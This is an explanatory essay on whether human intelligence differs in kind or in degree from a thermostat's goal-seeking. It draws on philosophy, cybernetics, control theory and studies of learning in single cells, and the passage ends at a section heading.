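# Thermostats and human minds: is the difference in intelligence one of kind, or of degree and aims?

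## What counts as a difference in kind

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off to keep that temperature near a chosen value. Philosophers and cognitive scientists often discuss it because it is about the simplest machine that seems to pursue a goal. Some hold that human intelligence is the same sort of thing on a vastly larger scale. Others hold that people have something a thermostat lacks altogether, but disagree about whether it is understanding, thoughts about the world, reasoning that works on any subject, or a living body with needs of its own.

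When a room with its thermostat set to 20 degrees cools to 18, a circuit closes, the boiler starts and the room warms up. In a house without central heating, someone feels the chill and lights a fire, and that room warms up too. Described coarsely, the two events match. But if the firewood is wet, the person can borrow some from a neighbour, put on a coat or go out for the evening. If the boiler is broken, the thermostat can only keep its circuit closed. The dispute is over whether the person is doing more of what the thermostat does, or something else.

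### Three claims that need separating

People who answer "more of the same" may have any of these in mind, and often run them together:

1. Human thinking is a physical process (the physical claim).
2. Competence at reaching goals forms a continuum, with thermostats near the bottom and people a long way up (the continuum claim).
3. Whatever difference remains lies in what each system aims at: one temperature in one room, say, against a career or a cure for a disease (the claim about aims).

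The physical claim can be true while the continuum claim is false. Brains might be entirely matter, and some arrangement of that matter might still yield an ability, such as grammar, that simpler arrangements lack entirely. The continuum claim could also be true while the physical claim is false, because a scale of competence measures only how well a system reaches its goals, not how it does so. People could stand at the top of a smooth scale even if an immaterial soul were partly responsible for their competence. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, the reprint of a 1967 lecture, the American philosopher Mortimer Adler (2007) imagined that researchers learned to converse with dolphins. That would put dolphins much closer to people, but Adler said it would not settle whether an immaterial factor was at work in both.

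Suppose the person in the cold house wants only a room at 20 degrees that evening. The person and the thermostat now have the same aim, but the person can still borrow dry wood, while the thermostat can only hold a circuit closed. They still differ in ability, even if thinking is physical and competence forms a continuum. It is also odd, but not contradictory, to keep the claim about aims and drop the continuum. If goal-seeking were all or nothing, so that a system either corrects its errors or doesn't, thermostats and people would both be full goal-seekers and would differ only in their aims.

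The biologist Michael Levin firmly defends the continuum claim. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) rejects any bright line between true cognition and "just physics", and ranks systems by how their behaviour can be changed. A mechanical clock has to be rewired, while a simple circuit that keeps some quantity steady only needs its target reset. Animals respond to rewards and punishments, and people can sometimes be persuaded by a good argument. Levin also warns against placing a system too high on this scale, since crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams doesn't help anyone predict or control it. He denies a bright line because evolution works gradually and engineers can build hybrids between any two natural kinds. Whether those reasons suffice depends on what a difference in kind is.

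### Degree, threshold and radical difference

Adler's book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967) is still useful for clarifying what counts as a difference in kind. Adler examines how human beings differ from everything else on earth. In the first chapter, reprinted as *The Question About Man* (Adler, 2011), he includes machines that people build to simulate human intelligence in the comparison.

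Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. A later restatement (Adler 2020, in *Intellect*) uses the example of two airport runways, one longer than the other. Another runway could always have a length in between. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have a backbone and invertebrates don't. One such property is enough, however many differences in degree there also are.

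Adler then divided differences in kind by what explains them. Some arise when an underlying quantity that varies continuously passes a critical value. He called these "superficial", but they are real differences in kind and can matter a great deal, so "threshold difference" is a clearer name. His example was water. People can walk on ice, swim in liquid water and inhale vapour, yet all three have the same chemical make-up and differ only in the motion of their molecules. When a pan of water is heated at sea level, its temperature rises smoothly until it boils at 100 degrees. The steam has no surface and expands to fill whatever space it can get, which water at 99 degrees does not do.

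In *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Judith Economos (1968) put the idea in symbols. P is the underlying quantity, N is its critical value, and Q is the new property. When x has Q and y lacks it, the full explanation is that P(x) is above N and P(y) is below it.

A radical difference in kind cannot be explained by an underlying difference in degree. For example, 7 is odd and 8 is even, but not because 8 has enough of some quantity to pass a threshold. Economos noticed that clear examples of properties without degrees tend to come from mathematics, and that physical ones are hard to find. Adler declined to name any radical difference in nature below the human level because he expected someone to find a difference in degree underneath it. He wrote that if human beings did differ radically from other animals, it would be the only breach in the continuity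 of nature. The category's only physical example would then be the case in dispute, which is a reason to treat the category with caution.

Gaps can also make a difference in degree look like a difference in kind. Adler (1966) illustrated this in a lecture, *The continuity of nature*, with a rainbow crossed by black bands. The colours between the bands look like separate kinds, but removing the bands restores the smooth series. Adler read Darwin's account of species in the same way. The intermediate forms died out, and the survivors look like separate kinds. The test for a difference in kind is whether intermediates are possible, and their absence today doesn't settle that.

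The gradual evolution and engineered hybrids in Levin's argument are good evidence against gaps of the black-band sort, but much weaker evidence against thresholds. Water can be heated gradually from 1 degree to 99, and it will still boil at 100. Similarly, in an unbroken series of systems from the thermostat to the person, each a little more competent than the last, some capacity might be wholly absent from the early members and present in the later ones. To find out, one has to follow each capacity along the series separately.

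### Where Adler drew the line

Adler himself thought that people differ from other animals in kind, because only people think with concepts. A trained rat can pick out triangles in front of it, but a person can understand what a triangle is with none in sight. For him, whether that difference was radical depended on whether the brain was enough to explain it. In another lecture, *Man and machine* (Adler, 1966), he granted that brain injuries disrupt conceptual thought, but replied that this shows only that the brain is necessary for it. He argued that the brain is not sufficient because concepts are universal, while whatever exists in matter is some particular thing. The concept of a triangle, for example, covers every triangle, so he concluded that it does not exist in matter.

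Economos answered that a brain need not contain a universal in order to think of one. The particular sounds a speaker makes are instances of a word, and brain states could likewise be particular physical instances of a general concept. This answer looks right, since the printed word "triangle" applies to all triangles even though it is only ink on a page.

Adler also proposed a test, taken from Descartes and Alan Turing, of whether a machine can hold a free-ranging conversation as a person does. Success would prove that matter can think, and so that the human difference in kind is superficial. Repeated failure would only make a radical difference more probable. Present-day chatbots can converse on almost any subject, which by Adler's own rule counts heavily against him. But success would support only the claim that matter can think. A person would still differ in kind from a rat or a thermostat,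 and a threshold would explain the difference.

Adler cared about the classification for moral reasons. He argued that if people differ from animals only in degree, the line between persons and things disappears, and nothing in principle would stop "superior" people from treating others as people now treat livestock. That inference is open to doubt, because a rule against mistreating people could rest, for example, on their capacity to suffer, which they share with many animals.

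The more serious problem with the scheme is that differences in kind are too easy to find. Economos pointed out that a man with two whole arms differs in kind from a man with one. Every physical object occupies a place that no other object does, so on a loose reading everything differs radically from everything else. She suggested restricting the properties that count, but even then found cases that seem to depend on how people define their concepts. For example, a volume of gas has a temperature and a single molecule doesn't, but that is because the concept of temperature isn't defined for single molecules. We therefore learn very little from the claim that people and thermostats differ in kind until somebody names the property and shows that it matters.

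### Definitions of intelligence

Intelligence is the obvious property to name, but it is also hard to define. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions, and Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still found none with wide agreement. Chen draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that it makes little sense to call a proposed definition of a vague everyday concept right or wrong, and that one can only ask whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals.

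Carnap also distinguished concepts that sort things into classes, such as "warm", from concepts that compare them, such as "warmer", and concepts that measure them, such as "temperature". If "intelligent" works like "warm", a thermostat either is intelligent or isn't, but if it works like "temperature", a thermostat may have a very low degree of intelligence. Choosing which sort of concept intelligence should be therefore partly settles whether the difference is one of degree or kind.

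William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of mind, and said that everyone uses it to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. Air bubbles that rise into an upturned jar of water stay trapped at the top, while a frog swims back down and escapes under the rim. Unlike the filings and the bubbles, Romeo and the frog try other means to the same end when they are blocked.

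The thermostat does badly on this criterion, though not quite as badly as the filings. Its only means is a switch, which it operates more often in cold weather than in mild. If the boiler is disconnected, the thermostat has no other way to heat the room, just as the filings have no way around the card. James did not say how many alternative routes would be enough, and he admitted that the boundary of the mental is vague.

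He also reported an argument from the German writer Liebmann that clockwork cannot notice that it is running too fast or too slow and try to correct itself, whereas a person who says "twice four are two" feels the mistake at once. A thermostat is a partial counterexample, because it corrects errors in the room's temperature but not in its own readings. If its sensor reads two degrees too high, it will keep the room two degrees too cold for years.

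Other definitions give clearer answers. Legg and Hutter reproduce a statement, signed by 52 experts, that treats intelligence as a very general mental capability involving reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. An ordinary thermostat does none of these things, so it has no intelligence by this definition, though a model that learns a household's routine might partly qualify. Legg and Hutter's own definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that definition, the thermostat may have some intelligence, since it achieves one goal in a narrow range of conditions. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the mathematical version of this definition as a continuous measure, running from the simplest reactive agents up to an ideal one.

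So the same device has no intelligence, a trace of it, or an uncertain amount, depending on the definition. The facts still matter, since someone who adopts James's criterion has to observe whether a system finds a way round an obstacle. But adopting Legg and Hutter's definition largely commits someone to a difference in degree before they have looked at any thermostats, and adopting the 52 signatories' statement largely commits them to a difference in kind.

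### Intentionality, computation and functionalism

Many of those who insist on a difference in kind would object that all these definitions leave out intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something, not intending to act. A belief that the kitchen is cold is about the kitchen, while a stone is not about anything. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room cools, which raises the question of whether its shape is *about* the temperature or merely varies with it. Philosophers also distinguish derived from original intentionality. The printed word "cold" has derived intentionality because it is about cold only through readers' use of it. A person's thought of the cold seems to be about the cold in its own right, which is original intentionality. The computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett instead asked when it is useful to describe a machine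 as having beliefs.

A system computes when its internal states change according to rules that can be specified without reference to the material that carries them out. Long division is the same procedure on paper, on an abacus or in a chip. By this standard even a thermostat computes a little, since "close the circuit below 19 degrees, open it above 21" is a rule that many materials could carry out.

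Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to, whatever it is made of. Similarly, a device with a metal strip and one with a microchip are both thermostats because they do the same job. John Searle objected that a machine could run the right program and still understand nothing. Even functionalists need not credit a thermostat with beliefs. Someone who believes that the room is cold may light a fire, apologise to a guest, or wonder whether the pipes will freeze, depending on what else they believe and want. A thermostat's state only closes a circuit, and a functionalist can consistently say that this is too little to make it a belief.

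## How a thermostat holds a temperature, and whether that is purpose

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together, which bends in the cold because one metal shrinks more than the other. When the strip bends far enough, it touches an electrical contact and the furnace lights. The room then warms until the strip straightens and breaks the circuit. Turning up the dial moves the contact closer to the strip, so they touch at a higher temperature. The strip is the sensor, and its distance from the contact depends on how far the room is from the setpoint, the temperature on the dial.

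Engineers call this negative feedback, because the device responds to a deviation by pushing the other way. In positive feedback the response adds to the deviation, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of such devices, begins with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who kept the water in a clock's tank at a constant level. A modern toilet tank works similarly. The open valve lets in water, which lifts a float that closes the valve, so the valve indirectly closes itself.

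### A worked example

Take an invented room whose temperature T follows this equation while the heater is on:

dT/dt = −0.2(T − T_out) + 6

The room loses 0.2 degrees per hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside temperature, T_out. While the heater is on, it adds 6 degrees per hour. The setpoint is 20 degrees, but the heater comes on at 19 and goes off at 21, because without a gap between the two it would switch on and off continually.

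Suppose it is 5 degrees outside. Near 20 degrees, the room loses about 3 degrees an hour with the heater off and gains about 3 with it on. It therefore takes about 40 minutes to drift down from 21 to 19, and another 40 to climb back. A timer that ran the heater half the time, whatever the temperature, would do just as well on average. The two come apart when the weather changes:

| Outside | Heater under the thermostat | Room under the thermostat | Average room under the timer |
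|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 40 minutes on, 40 off | 19 to 21 °C | 20 °C |
| −5 °C | about 2 hours on, 24 minutes off | 19 to 21 °C | 10 °C |
| −15 °C | always on | settles at 15 °C | 0 °C |

When it is −5 degrees outside, the thermostat runs the heater five-sixths of the time, although no part of it measures the outside temperature. It responds only to the temperature of the room, so it handles an open window the same way as a frost. When it is −15 outside, the heater is too weak to bring the room to the set temperature. At 15 degrees, the room loses 6 degrees an hour, which is as much as the heater supplies, so it gets no warmer even though the thermostat keeps the heater on.

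A marble in a bowl also returns to one point after a nudge, but gravity and the slope bring it back, and nothing in the marble registers how far it has moved. A room with its heater stuck on behaves like the marble. If it is 5 degrees outside, the room will drift to 35 degrees from any starting temperature. That resting point changes with the weather, just as the marble's moves if someone tilts the bowl, while a working thermostat holds the room near 20 degrees when the weather changes. A thermostat can also go wrong because its sensor measures only the air around it. A candle under the sensor will keep the heater off while the rest of the room freezes. The marble can't go wrong in this way because its return doesn't depend on a measurement.

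### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns. Its job, as Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, explains, was to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth they then wrote a short paper that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set aside what things are made of and classified them only by how their outputs relate to their inputs. They made four successive divisions:

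1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. A torpedo that homes in on a ship qualifies. A roulette wheel doesn't, and neither does a clock, which runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition.
3. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for that.
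4. Feedback behaviour is predictive if it aims at where the goal is going to be. An amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be.

Predictions differ in order, according to how many paths must be foreseen. The cat has to foresee one path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, the target's and the stone's. "Teleological" here means only "controlled by negative feedback", without the traditional implication that a future end somehow explains present events.

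Rosenblueth and colleagues don't mention thermostats, but a thermostat with its furnace fits beside the amoeba in their classification, as active, purposeful, feedback-controlled and non-predictive. Human behaviour is also active, purposeful and feedback-controlled, but it is predictive. They suggested that the gap in behaviour between humans and other mammals may lie partly in people's capacity for high orders of prediction. That would be a difference in degree, though perhaps with a threshold.

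Their best evidence that people use this mechanism came from cases where it fails. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots its target in one direction and then the other, by more each time. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, lifts a glass of water, the hand moves in a very similar way, swinging in growing arcs as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This is good evidence about how people steer a hand towards a glass, but much weaker evidence about how they come to want a drink or decide to leave the glass for someone else.

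### Does this make everything purposeful?

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the paper's definitions of behaviour and goals covered almost anything. The paper counted any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that this includes an object that stays perfectly still while other things move around it. A goal required only a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in biology, recounts two of Taylor's counterexamples. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day has reached a definite correlation with an event, and a roulette wheel with a weight on one side reliably reaches a final position. Taylor also imagined a torpedo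 pulled towards a ship by a cable, which closes on its target and follows if the ship turns.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. They described a car that follows a man down a road to run him over, and asked what difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and controls were steering instead of a driver. They insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying the structure of the thing that acts. But they also made a concession by adding, as Nahas notes, a class of passive purposeful behaviour that covers compass needles and weighted roulette wheels.

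That concession seems too generous. A compass needle settles towards north much as a marble settles in a bowl, and if both have purposes, saying that thermostats and people have them tells us little. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have excluded the torpedo on the cable without giving up their method. The two torpedoes behave alike only until someone interferes with them. A decoy that imitates the ship's signal will divert the homing torpedo but not the one on the cable. This is still a test of behaviour, and it shows whether a measurement controls what the object does. The thermostat passes the test, as the candle shows, while the marble and the stopped clock fail it.

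So systems with negative feedback form a real class, despite Taylor's examples. Whether belonging to that class amounts to purpose is harder to say. In a further reply, Taylor argued that purpose also requires a desire for some result and a belief that the behaviour would bring it about. The philosopher Hans Jonas complained that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. According to Nahas, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already considered the thermostat in 1917 and doubted that keeping an equilibrium was enough. For Perry, an act is a means to an end only if the creature has selected it because it works. The creature must have a fixed higher tendency that determines what counts as success, and lower tendencies that it tries out and drops.

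Perry also noticed a difficulty with treating goals as objects in the environment. Someone can hunt for a pin when there is no pin in the house to give off signals. The homing torpedo is a poor model of this, and the thermostat is a better one. On the −15 degree day, the room may never have been at 20 degrees, and it will not reach 20 while the frost lasts. The thermostat still works towards that target, which exists only as the position of a contact inside it. This is far from imagining a pin, but it does mean that a simple machine can pursue a goal that is not present in its surroundings.

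### Bacteria and running totals

An on-off thermostat keeps its room swinging between 19 and 21 degrees. An obvious improvement is to make the heat proportional to the error. Suppose the heater supplies 2 degrees an hour for every degree the room is below 20. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room settles at about 18.6, and when it is −5, at about 17.7. The room can't reach 20, because the error would then be zero and the heat would stop.

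Integral feedback removes this leftover error. The controller keeps a running total of the error and sets the heat by that total. While the room is too cold, the total grows and the heat rises. If the room gets too warm, the total shrinks and the heat falls. The total stops changing only when the error is exactly zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at 20 degrees. The total then keeps the heat at the rate needed to hold that temperature, which is 3 degrees an hour when it is 5 degrees outside and 5 degrees an hour when it is −5 degrees.

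The bacterium *Escherichia coli* does something similar with chemicals. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When its receptors detect more food, the signal that triggers tumbling weakens, and the cell swims straight for longer. But if the food stays at the new level, tumbling returns to its old rate. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* explains that our sense of smell does much the same when we stop noticing an odour that a newcomer to the room detects at once. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that the bacterium returns to its old tumbling rate through integral feedback, a result that *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* sets out in terms of control theory.

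The cell keeps the running total as chemical tags, called methyl groups, on its receptors. One enzyme adds tags and another removes them. More tags make a receptor more active. Extra food makes the receptors less active, and the second enzyme then removes fewer tags than the first adds, so tags accumulate until activity returns to normal. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats this process as the controller and shows that it also lets the cell sense change over time. The number of tags reflects how much food there was a moment ago, so any departure from normal activity means that conditions are getting better or worse. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, the cell also responds to proportional changes, so a rise from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as one from 100 to 110.

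So the loop holds the cell's own signalling steady, not its location or the concentration of food around it. Finding food is a consequence. It is less clear how well this works in a moving cell. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that each turn a cell makes changes what it will sense next, so its receptors may seldom be near their resting state.

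The thermostat has the same kind of memory as the bacterium, but much less of it. When a room is at exactly 20 degrees, the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room last touched 19 or 21. The thermostat therefore carries one yes-or-no fact about the past, while the bacterium carries a quantity that can take many values.

### The homeostat

If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it turns the heater on when the room is too warm, the room will keep getting hotter and the thermostat will never correct the mistake. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from such a mistake. He named it after the physiologist Walter Cannon's word "homeostasis" and, according to Nahas, meant it as a model of adaptation and learning.

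Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled a current to the other three. Pushing one magnet moved all four, and with suitable connections they all returned to the centre, which is ordinary feedback. But each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, which set the strength and direction of its connections more or less at random. If a magnet strayed too far and stayed there, the switch moved one step at a time until the machine reached a combination that brought the magnets back. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand, and the magnets would run to their limits before the machine reached a new combination that worked.

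The homeostat meets much of Perry's demand. The limits on its needles stay fixed and determine what counts as success, while the machine tries and replaces its connections. It also does better than the thermostat by William James's criterion, since it tries other means when one fails.

Under the definition in the previous section, the homeostat differs from a thermostat in kind, because it can change its own wiring and a thermostat can't. Yet Ashby added only a second feedback loop, which detects whether the first is working, and hardly anyone would call the result a mind. So adding a few switches can create a difference in kind very near the bottom of the scale of intelligence.

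The machine's weakness is that it searches blindly, keeping no record of what has worked before. If Ashby restored the original connection and the needles ran off again, it would start searching again from scratch. Its four 25-position switches have only 390,625 combinations, and many of them work, but blind search soon becomes hopeless in larger systems. If 20 two-way switches must all be right at once, random settings will take about a million tries on average. If the machine could detect when each switch was right and leave it alone, about 40 tries would do. Much of the difference between a homeostat and an animal that learns is that the animal keeps its partial successes.

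### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title were right, anything that controls its surroundings well would have to represent them internally, and the thermostat would have a little of what many people think makes minds special.

The theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that detects S and takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. A regulator counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured predictability by the entropy of Z, which is −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as probability spreads more evenly across the possible outcomes.

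A numerical example illustrates the main step of the proof. Suppose the room ends up comfortable 70% of the time and cold 30% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. In one state, which occurs 20% of the time, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to comfort and one that leads to cold. If it always took the first action in that state, the split would become 80 to 20, and the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits. So a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes can't be optimal. An optimal regulator could still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but that is needlessly complex, so the simplest optimal regulator assigns one action to each state.

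That is all the theorem proves. Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model because it maps states of the system to actions, but "heater on when cold, off when warm" already does that, and so does "heater always on" where that is optimal. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, because a broken heater that leaves the room at 5 degrees every night gives perfectly predictable outcomes. The regulator also has direct access to the system's state, so it has nothing to work out, though working things out is most of what people want a model for.

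The researcher John Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In his version, the regulator receives only partial evidence about the system and must store what it needs from it. A second signal later specifies which of many possible goals to pursue. Suppose two pieces of evidence make different states of the system likely. If at least one possible goal calls for different actions in the two cases, the regulator must store them differently, or it will sometimes choose badly. When the range of goals is wide enough for this to hold for every such pair, the smallest store that still allows the best action contains only the probability of each state given the evidence. That store deserves to be called a model, because the regulator gathers the information before it receives the goal the information will serve.

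A system with a wider range of goals may need to distinguish situations that a thermostat can treat as the same. A thermostat with integral feedback settles at 5 degrees of heat an hour when it is −5 outside. It settles at the same figure when it is 5 outside and an open window has raised the rate of heat loss from 0.2 to a third. Its running total is the same in both cases. This doesn't matter for a device that only has to hold 20 degrees, because both cases need the same heat. But a person in the room may later have to decide whether to close the window, protect the pipes or find a child's winter coat, and must be able to tell the two cases apart to do so.

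This weakens the claim that people and thermostats differ only in their aims. Under Wentworth's conditions, nothing with a wide enough range of aims can be as simple inside as a thermostat. Those conditions require the best possible action and no wasted storage, and no animal achieves either. So the result gives a reason to expect creatures with many purposes to have internal models, but it doesn't prove that any particular creature has one.

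## Learning in cells, gene networks and physical materials

A thermostat responds to its thousandth cold night as it did to its first. People get better at keeping a house warm because they find out which logs burn well and which windows leak. Learning would be a natural way to distinguish minds from mechanisms if only creatures with minds improved through experience. Biologists and physicists have looked for learning in single cells, simulated networks of genes and circuits made of resistors.

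Broadly defined, learning is any lasting and useful change in an organism's behaviour that results from its experience. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, note that this definition also includes processes not usually called learning, such as growing up. Many researchers therefore add a requirement about what happens inside the organism. Some require that connections change in strength, as they do between nerve cells. Others require that the organism extract information from experience and store it to guide later behaviour.

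Most research on learning in cells concerns two simple kinds. In habituation, an organism stops reacting to a harmless, repeated stimulus, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. In Pavlovian conditioning, a neutral signal that reliably comes before food or pain begins to produce a response by itself, as when a dog salivates at the sound of a bell.

### Slime moulds on bitter bridges

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* lives in damp forest litter. It is a single cell, but it contains millions of nuclei and can cover 900 square centimetres (Reid, 2023, *Thoughts from the forest floor*). It crawls towards food and away from bitter chemicals.

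In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) trained 410 slime moulds. Each day for five days, every slime mould had to cross a short bridge of agar jelly to reach a patch of oats. The bridge contained quinine for 140 of them and caffeine for 70, and was plain for the other 200.

On the first day, the slime moulds with plain bridges took about an hour to move onto the bridge and another hour to cross. Those with quinine on the bridge took two and a half hours to move onto it and four hours to cross, and they crossed as a narrow strand instead of a broad front. Caffeine held them back for almost five hours at the start but didn't slow the crossing. By the end of training, the quinine group crossed about twice as fast as on the first day, and the caffeine group started much sooner. On the sixth day, both groups were still a little more hesitant than slime moulds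 on plain agar, but much less hesitant than slime moulds meeting the chemicals for the first time.

A slime mould might also react less because it is worn out. Boisseau and colleagues checked this by swapping the chemicals. Slime moulds used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as slime moulds new to it, and those used to caffeine avoided quinine just as strongly. After two days on bridges without either chemical, the avoidance of quinine returned fully and that of caffeine partly.

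The swap rules out general fatigue, but it doesn't rule out a change in the sensors. A cell that had lost some of its quinine receptors would ignore quinine and still avoid caffeine. Boisseau and colleagues suggest this as a possible mechanism, and they think the change happens in the sensors rather than at some central level. *E. coli* also adjusts its receptors, as the previous section explained. The slime mould's adjustment lasts much longer, from one day's crossing to the next, but that looks like a difference in degree.

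The memory may even be the quinine itself. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment, which again produced habituation, after four days. It also cites evidence that slime moulds absorb and retain quinine. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that an untrained slime mould acquires tolerance when it fuses with a trained one, which could be because the two cells share the quinine. Absorbed quinine is probably not the entire memory, though. During training, the tubes inside the slime moulds changed from a branching tree to a mesh, and disrupting that mesh seems to have affected what they had learned.

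All this counts as learning under the broad definition, whichever mechanism is right. But if a residue of quinine can serve as a memory, a system that has a memory can be very simple.

### Two memories in one cell

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long that lives in ponds and contracts into a ball when something jolts it. It can't feed while contracted. *Habituation as optimal filtering* argues that the cell therefore does better in choppy water if it ignores harmless knocks.

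For *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), researchers at Harvard tapped dishes of *Stentor* 60 times, at intervals of one to three minutes, let the cells rest for one to five hours, then tapped 60 more times. They recorded 100 cells under each of 12 combinations of tap interval and rest length, which gave 144,000 responses. The cells contracted less and less often as the tapping continued, recovered during the rest, and habituated faster the second time, as animals do.

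A single running total can't explain the faster relearning. Suppose each tap adds to a total that slowly decays, and the cell contracts less often when the total is high. Once a rested cell contracts as readily as it did at the beginning, its total must be back where it began, leaving nothing to speed up the second round. So the cell needs another store that outlasts the first, and the Harvard results fit a chain in which one decaying total feeds another.

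An integral controller already keeps one running total, and an engineer could add a second without inventing a new kind of part. *Stentor* seems to keep a second total using ordinary cell chemistry. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor*, concluded that the cell forms the memory by modifying touch receptors across its surface, and that it has to make new proteins to forget. When a habituated cell divides, its daughters can stay habituated.

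Even cells that have no use for a shrinking response can show one. In *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020) gave human embryonic kidney cells a light-sensitive protein and repeatedly shone light on them. The cells' electrical response shrank over the session and recovered when the light stopped. A kidney cell gains nothing by ignoring light, so this result fits the usual description of habituation but not the broad definition of learning, which requires the change to be useful.

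### The dispute over Paramecium

Conditioning would be a bigger step, because the cell would have to link two different things. The psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported such a link in 1952 in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third dip. Afterwards, more cells clung to a clean wire than before the training, and more than in an untrained group. A group exposed only to clean wires showed no change, so familiarity with the wire was not enough to produce the effect.

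Gelber then showed that the response disappeared in the dark. It lasted for three hours after widely spaced training, but not after the same training bunched together. Gershman and colleagues point out that spaced training has a similar advantage in bees and people.

Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the baited wire left bacteria in the fluid, and that the cells were gathering around leftover food. His samples from near the wire contained many bacteria. Gelber replied that she stirred the fluid between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated the experiment and obtained Gelber's main result, but the effect vanished when they stirred the culture vigorously before a further test. The argument is therefore over what caused the effect. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* presents the critics' case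 but acknowledges that the stirring might have disturbed the cells enough to erase what they had learned.

Gershman and colleagues offer a different explanation. In animals, conditioning fades if food becomes as common without the signal as with it. Stirring spread the bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer predicted food. They conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning.

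That verdict seems too strong. Animals usually need repeated experience of food without the signal before they stop responding, but Katz and Deterline's cells had only a short time after a single stir. Leftover bacteria explain the result more directly. A better test would be to move trained cells into fresh fluid, let them settle and then lower a clean wire.

Other studies of *Paramecium* show why the controls matter so much. In 1940, French found that the cells got faster at escaping from a tube by swimming down and out of it, apparently because they had learned that this brought relief. Hinkle and Wood later found that *Stentor* in tubes also swam downwards more and more, even when the exit was at the top. Better evidence of learning comes from a 1979 experiment by Hennessey and colleagues, in which *Paramecium* learned to avoid a vibration paired with an unpleasant stimulus. When the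 two came at unrelated times, the learning disappeared, as it should if the cells were linking them.

A failed replication can also mislead. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeseli* responds to repeated irritation with a series of different actions. It bends away, reverses the beat of its hairs, contracts and finally lets go and swims off. Two later researchers used the wrong species and couldn't reproduce this, and specialists largely dismissed his account. A 2019 study of the right species supported Jennings.

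In *Where Association Ends*, Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research and found no adequate evidence that single-celled organisms are capable of associative learning, which includes conditioning. They noted that researchers had experimented on *Paramecium* and amoebae for more than a century. Since then, Samuel Gershman's group has reported associative learning in *Stentor*. According to Refractor, Gershman was surprised that the experiment worked. The researchers gave the cells a weak tap followed by a strong one every 45 seconds. Strong taps alone might make a cell more reactive to any stimulus, so the crucial comparison is with cells that receive the same taps unpaired.

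### Conditioning in gene networks

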